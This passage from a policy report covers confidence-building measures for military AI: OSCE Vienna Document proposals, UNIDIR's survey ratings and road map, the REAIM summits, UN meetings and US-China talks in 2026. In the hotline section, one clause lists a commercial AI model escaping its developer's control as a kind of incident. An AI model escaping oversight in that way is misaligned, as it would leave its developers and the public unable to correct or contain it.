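Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, makes a proposal that is more detailed than Puscas's list. He would extend procedures already familiar to states from the 2011 Vienna Document. When states exchange defence plans, they would add information about AI in their budgets, research, equipment and doctrine. Other states could ask for clarification, and senior officers could discuss the answers at the OSCE's existing seminar on military doctrine.

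Under the Vienna Document, states also demonstrate new types of major weapons to one another. A country could show how an armoured vehicle finds its way around an obstacle while keeping the algorithm and training data secret. Observers would learn what the army uses AI for, but little about how the vehicle performs in bad conditions.

Miotto would handle accidents through the existing procedure for hazardous military incidents. The state whose forces are involved informs the others through a contact point, and any affected state can ask for an explanation. Governments would then record the place, the type of system and the nature of the incident in a shared repository.

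In 2013 the UN's space experts devised a test for measures of this kind. It poses the questions who, what, why, when and how twice, once about carrying out the measure and once about confirming that a state has done so. Applied to an incident notice about a stray drone, it might give these answers:

| | Carrying it out | Confirming it |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The drone's owner, through its contact point | The state that receives the notice |
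| What | A report of the drone's position, type and apparent fault | A timed message that matches the radar track |
| Why | To give the other side a reason to hold fire | To show that the channel works and the reports are accurate |
| When | As soon as operators lose control, with a fuller report later | In exercises beforehand and in a review afterwards |
| How | A call, then a written message over a secure network | A comparison with the receiving state's own sensor records |

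The receiving state can confirm everything here except the fault. Radar can show that the drone crossed the border where its owner said it did, but it cannot show that a fault was the cause.

Miotto's plan covers less than Puscas's list. It applies only to the kinds of equipment the Vienna Document covers, such as tanks and combat aircraft, which leaves out warships and nuclear command. Norland's patrol boat would need a separate naval arrangement, such as the incidents agreement that Horowitz and Scharre proposed. Miotto also doesn't expect states to update the Vienna Document soon, because Russia's war against Ukraine has destroyed much of the trust they would need. Until then, any government that wanted to apply the document's procedures to AI would have to do so voluntarily.

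## How states rated the measures and what they have adopted

In late May 2024, UNIDIR held a closed workshop where delegates from selected countries in every UN regional group rated the measures on Puscas's list. Puscas had turned her ten suggestions into sixteen options, since a government can often carry out the same idea in two ways. The delegates scored each option from 1 (none) to 4 (high) on "acceptability", meaning political acceptance and feasibility, and on "impact", meaning the good they expected it to do.

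| Option | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Share experience of writing strategies | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Brief other disarmament bodies on AI and proliferation | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Publish lessons from testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Support Track II exchanges | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
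| Hold military talks on uses other than weapons | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Pay to train legal reviewers | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Tighten domestic controls on proliferation | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Support civilian research on AI safety | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Agree on limits for high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Hold talks between national experts on safety terms and standards | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Publish the steps in legal reviews | 3.0 | 3.3 |
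| Write a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Create a new international mechanism on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Create a UN expert group on CBMs | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Delegates rated nearly all the measures at least moderately acceptable, but the ones they found most acceptable were rarely the ones they expected to have the most impact. National strategies ranked first for acceptability but in the middle for impact. Delegates expected limits on high-risk uses to have the most impact, yet ranked them eleventh for acceptability.

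The difference seems to depend on what a government has to commit to. Adopting a strategy is politically easy, and many countries still lacked one. Limits on use would lead to something like a joint declaration, and Puscas suspects that this commitment deterred some delegates. Military talks on escalation deal with equally dangerous situations but oblige officers only to talk, which may be why they scored well on both scales.

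Delegates showed the same reluctance, on a smaller scale, about legal reviews. They were more willing to pay to train other countries' reviewers than to publish their own procedures. Puscas thinks some governments might see the merits of the code of conduct and still not promote it, because they want a treaty on autonomous weapons and a code could weaken their position in Geneva.

New institutions ranked last, and one view at the workshop was that states should avoid "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions". However, some respondents gave a new international mechanism high scores, and the delegates rated less formal ways of discussing AI safety more favourably.

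### How far to trust the scores

Puscas warns that the results illustrate one consultation and that a larger group might have answered differently. Her account of the survey does not give the number of respondents. If twenty people voted, two of them changing their scores by one point would move an average by 0.1, so the gap between 3.4 and 3.5 is close to meaningless. The 1.2-point gap between national strategies and the expert group is much harder to explain by a couple of changed votes.

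The workshop also followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Readers cannot tell whether American, Chinese or Russian delegates took part, or how they voted. This is a serious gap because the measures are meant to work between rivals. A high average rating for military dialogue from countries on friendly terms is weak evidence that two hostile navies would talk to each other.

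Scoring a measure also does not commit anyone to adopting it. Some participants said that most of the measures were desirable in theory and that their answers reflected what seemed feasible at the time.

The survey scores do not capture a disagreement among delegates over regional measures. In discussion, several noted that these had worked well for cybersecurity and asked whether AI should start with them too. Others feared that small groups would each develop their own standards, which would then be "impossible" to turn into common ones. Most treated regional and global measures as complementary. Delegates also wanted help for countries that do not develop AI, partly because a government without its own experts would struggle to carry out the measures it had agreed to. Some worried that talk of CBMs would overstate the risks and draw attention away from benefits such as better protection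 of civilians.

### UNIDIR's 2025 road map

A year later, six UNIDIR researchers, Puscas among them, published a ten-step plan for governing military AI in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025). They recommended four kinds of CBM, under which armed forces would exchange information voluntarily, notify others of certain exercises or deployments that involve AI, form joint groups of technical experts on safety, and report incidents and near misses so that all could learn from them. Like Puscas's reports, the plan presents its authors' views and not necessarily UNIDIR's.

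Notification and incident reporting were not among the sixteen options of 2024, so they have no scores. All four kinds of measure concern transparency or cooperation, so limits on use, which the delegates had rated highest for impact, would have to be adopted some other way. Persi Paoli and colleagues want states to agree on core principles first and develop them later into voluntary norms, perhaps as a code of conduct. They add that such norms would leave states free to negotiate binding rules on particular uses, including autonomous weapons.

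The road map puts all this under one new United Nations process, although a UN expert group on CBMs received the lowest scores in the survey. The two proposals differ, because a broad forum on military AI could replace several scattered discussions, while a group on CBMs alone would add another. States could also carry out each part of the plan separately, and the plan encourages regional organisations to write their own CBMs, so a stalled UN process need not delay the rest.

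Persi Paoli and colleagues also submitted the road map to the UN when the Secretary-General was collecting views on military AI. Several of its ideas came up again in the UN discussions of 2026, but many were already in circulation, so this does not show that the road map influenced the discussions.

### National strategies come first

The measure that delegates found easiest to accept has also had the most practical support. In 2024 UNIDIR drafted guidelines for national strategies on AI in security and defence. In October 2026 it published *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI in Security*, which covers technical, legal and political questions. UNIDIR (2026) reports that the number of national and regional AI strategies is growing.

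These guidelines are narrower than the option in the survey, which concerned AI strategies in general. The narrower kind is probably more useful for building confidence. A neighbouring army can learn little from a civilian strategy about start-ups and schools. The defence strategy called for in the road map would name priority areas, including which applications to pursue or avoid, and a rival could compare it with what the armed forces later do.

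Guidelines can help, but a government still has to write the strategy, publish enough of it for outsiders to learn something, and follow it.

### REAIM and the absent powers

The REAIM summits have produced voluntary commitments faster than the UN has, but not from all the countries that matter most. The Netherlands started the series to widen the debate beyond autonomous weapons. Governments met in The Hague in February 2023, in Seoul in September 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, on 4–5 February 2026, according to GCSP's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (2026). The Spanish summit was postponed from September 2025, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

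The Seoul summit's blueprint for action, REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, affirms that states must develop and use military AI in accordance with international law, and stresses the importance of national strategies, principles and legislation. Governments could endorse these points without revealing anything new about their forces to a rival.

The United States, China and Russia were all missing from the Spanish government's list of states that endorsed the A Coruña declaration. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* explains that the organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. The United States and China could have endorsed the declaration but did not. At the UN meeting in June, Russia called the REAIM process "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of trying to impose ready-made solutions on everyone else.

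REAIM can therefore help its supporters agree on good practice, but it cannot yet give them a shared procedure for a crisis with Russia. According to Just Security, there is slightly more scope for agreement with the United States, which has become less supportive of the summits but has not rejected them as firmly as it has rejected a UN role in governing AI. Kenya will host the next summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

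The United States had also led a voluntary scheme, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It won considerable support among like-minded states, but the United States then suspended its work on it. A scheme that depends on one government can stall when that government changes its mind, even if no state formally withdraws.

Companies that build military AI also have a voluntary framework of responsible behaviour, which UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched at the 2026 summit. It fills a gap in measures written for governments, since suppliers decide much about how a system is designed, tested and updated. Its value depends on whether suppliers change their practice.

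### Two UN resolutions and a three-day meeting

The UN has so far given states a forum to discuss military AI but no set of confidence-building measures to carry out. General Assembly resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024, asked the Secretary-General to gather views on military AI and write a report, which came out in June 2025. Resolution 80/58, adopted in December 2025, called for a three-day informal exchange about that report.

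An "overwhelming majority" of countries supported the second resolution, according to Small Wars Journal. China voted in favour, but the United States and Russia voted against it. American officials argued that settling the future of AI at the UN would grossly violate national sovereignty.

The exchange, held in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026, was the first UN meeting of its kind on military AI as a whole. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that experts described systems already in use, including the Maven Smart System, which helped American forces identify targets in Iran earlier that year. Many participants warned that faster decisions leave less time for human judgment and make unintended escalation more likely, which is also Geiß's main argument.

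Participants' proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed anything binding. According to Klare, participants reached no consensus on measures but largely agreed that they should meet again.

The agenda may be part of the reason. The meeting had thirteen sessions and began with what "AI in the military domain" means. Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026) note in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* that it set aside a single hour for existing and emerging proposals on rules. Giacomo Persi Paoli, the lead author of UNIDIR's road map, used that hour to argue that states should build on their existing frameworks for AI in general. Joris and her co-authors, who work for human rights organisations, also object that the official sessions hardly discussed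 the companies that supply armed forces, and that most of the big technology firms in the field took no active part.

The United States did not attend, which limited how much the meeting could build confidence, because other governments could not question American officials about Maven or anything else. Russia and China both criticised the United States, with no American delegate there to respond. China accused Washington of weak oversight of its AI companies.

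### A working group that might take up CBMs

Most states in Geneva wanted a new UN process on military AI, and many favoured an open-ended working group, which any UN member can join. Just Security reports that several thought such a group would work only if it focused on particular topics, such as confidence-building measures (CBMs). This is a step forward, because governments had previously said little about CBMs for AI outside the autonomous weapons talks.

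The workshop result also seems to contradict the 2024 survey. Governments may have become more willing to set up a new body, or the workshop may have had an unusual mix of delegates. The workshop question also differed from the survey question. A UN group of governmental experts under the General Assembly usually admits a limited number of countries, while a working group open to all lets smaller states take part but does not provide the staff they need to do so.

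The larger obstacle is how such a group would decide. Russia said it did not object to a dialogue on military AI, provided it worked by consensus and included all the big powers. Because the United States was refusing to take part, the second condition would prevent the dialogue from starting. Russia also proposed holding the talks in the UN Disarmament Commission, which makes recommendations by consensus. Earlier in the year, the United States had opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies there, so the commission met only informally. Just Security suggests the Russian proposal may be "mischievous".

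A consensus rule might reassure the United States and Russia, since either could block a text it disliked. It would also create the same difficulty that has slowed the autonomous weapons talks for years. But the rule should harm confidence-building measures less than it would a treaty, because states can still adopt them in smaller groups. If one government blocks a common system for giving notice of uncrewed naval patrols, two neighbours can still agree to notify each other, although other states would not take part.

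The timing was also awkward. The General Assembly's disarmament committee met in October, a month before the weapons convention's Review Conference was due to consider the future of the autonomous weapons talks. Many governments wanted to know the outcome before committing to a second process. The conference only partly settled this, leaving open whether the talks should lead to binding rules.

South Korea, which sponsored resolution 80/58 with the Netherlands, asked states to use the months after June to work out possible next steps. Joris and colleagues say the decision falls to the General Assembly's 81st session, which runs until September 2027.

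### Borrowing from cybersecurity

UNIDIR's *From Cyberspace to AI*, published in September 2026, examines what future talks on military AI could learn from the norms of responsible behaviour that states have agreed for cyberspace, including on cooperation, accountability and confidence-building.

Cyber weapons are a natural comparison for military AI. Their software is as hard to inspect as a drone's, yet governments have agreed on voluntary norms and set up a directory of contact points. Extending that directory to military AI would cost little compared with building a new one. But an official who handles calls about hacked power stations may know nothing about a patrol boat that has stopped responding to commands, so each country would also have to connect its cyber contact with its armed forces.

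An AI failure can also leave less time to respond than a network intrusion. Officials may spend weeks working out who broke into a network, but a frigate captain watching a boat approach may have only ten minutes. A contact list that works well enough for intrusions could be too slow for the captain unless the two sides have practised using it.

### The United States and China in autumn 2026

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). These are the two governments Geiß most wanted to see act. The dialogue and the channel would both count as cooperation measures, and the channel resembles the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow.

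After announcing a hotline, the two sides still have to decide who answers it, at what hours and about what. An "AI incident" could be a drone that strays over a border, a cyberattack by an AI agent or a commercial model that escapes its developer's control, and each would need a different official to answer. A joint exercise would be better evidence that the hotline works than another summit statement.

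Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while according to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

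If both governments meant it, this would be a constraint measure of the kind that the 2024 delegates expected to do the most good. It would also be broad, covering decision-support software as well as weapons. But an officer who has only a few seconds to consider each target a machine suggests, and approves them all, is involved in the decision without controlling much of it. Without an agreed text, the two armed forces have no common wording to turn into orders, and neither government can cite a specific provision that the other has broken.

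Geiß had called on both countries to act when he spoke in Beijing in June. These steps came a few months later, but the timing does not show that he or UNIDIR had any part in them.
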